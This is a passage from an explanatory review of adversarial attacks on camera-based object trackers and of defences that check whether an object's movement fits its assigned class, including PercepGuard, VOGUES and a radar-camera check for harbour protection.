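Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth measurements from lidar or a second camera, so that the tracker can tell apart two people whose boxes overlap in the image. Another option is a motion model that allows for sudden changes of speed. StrongSORT's adaptive filter may explain why it did so well against real people, but StrongSORT was also the slowest tracker. Tuning a tracker to expect unusual movement could cause more identity switches among people walking normally. A defence should not raise the bracketed figures, so they are as important as the attack rates.

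### Checking the label against the movement

An object's history can also help detect a false label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's movement fits its assigned class. In real-world experiments, PercepGuard detected an average of 96% of the attacks that made a camera system misclassify an object.

The PercepGuard defence works only if an object's history survives a change of label. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes PercepGuard as examining an object's bounding boxes from the last ten frames. If the tracker opens a new record when the label changes, PercepGuard has only one box to examine when the label is most suspect. At ten frames per second, collecting the other nine would take 0.9 seconds.

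An attacker who knows about the check can also try to satisfy it. *FlyTrap* reports an attack on camera systems that follow a person, and PercepGuard raised the alarm only 2.8% of the time. PercepGuard's false alarm rate is about 5%, so it was less likely to raise the alarm during the attack than in ordinary use. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents a later defence that is harder to evade. Attackers who adapted to it needed distortions 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers.

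*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) points out that PercepGuard measures movement with the same camera that supplies the label, so one attack can falsify both. Reifschneider's defence, which protects harbours from disguised uncrewed boats, takes the label from a camera and the movement from radar. It raises the alarm if a vessel travels too fast, or approaches the protected site too fast, for the class the camera assigned.

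The evaluation resembles the replaced version of the paired test. Each simulated attack begins with the recorded track of a harmless vessel, then becomes a hostile approach. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, the check on approach speed flagged 94% to 95% of them, while a check on the boat's speed alone flagged 12%. The tracks came from ships' own position broadcasts instead of radar, so real radar errors could change these results.

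Reifschneider also measured how often the two checks together flagged harmless vessels. The rate was 4.9% for all traffic but 12.3% for recreational boats, whose normal movements probably vary more. If 80 recreational boats approached a harbour each day, about ten would trigger false alarms.
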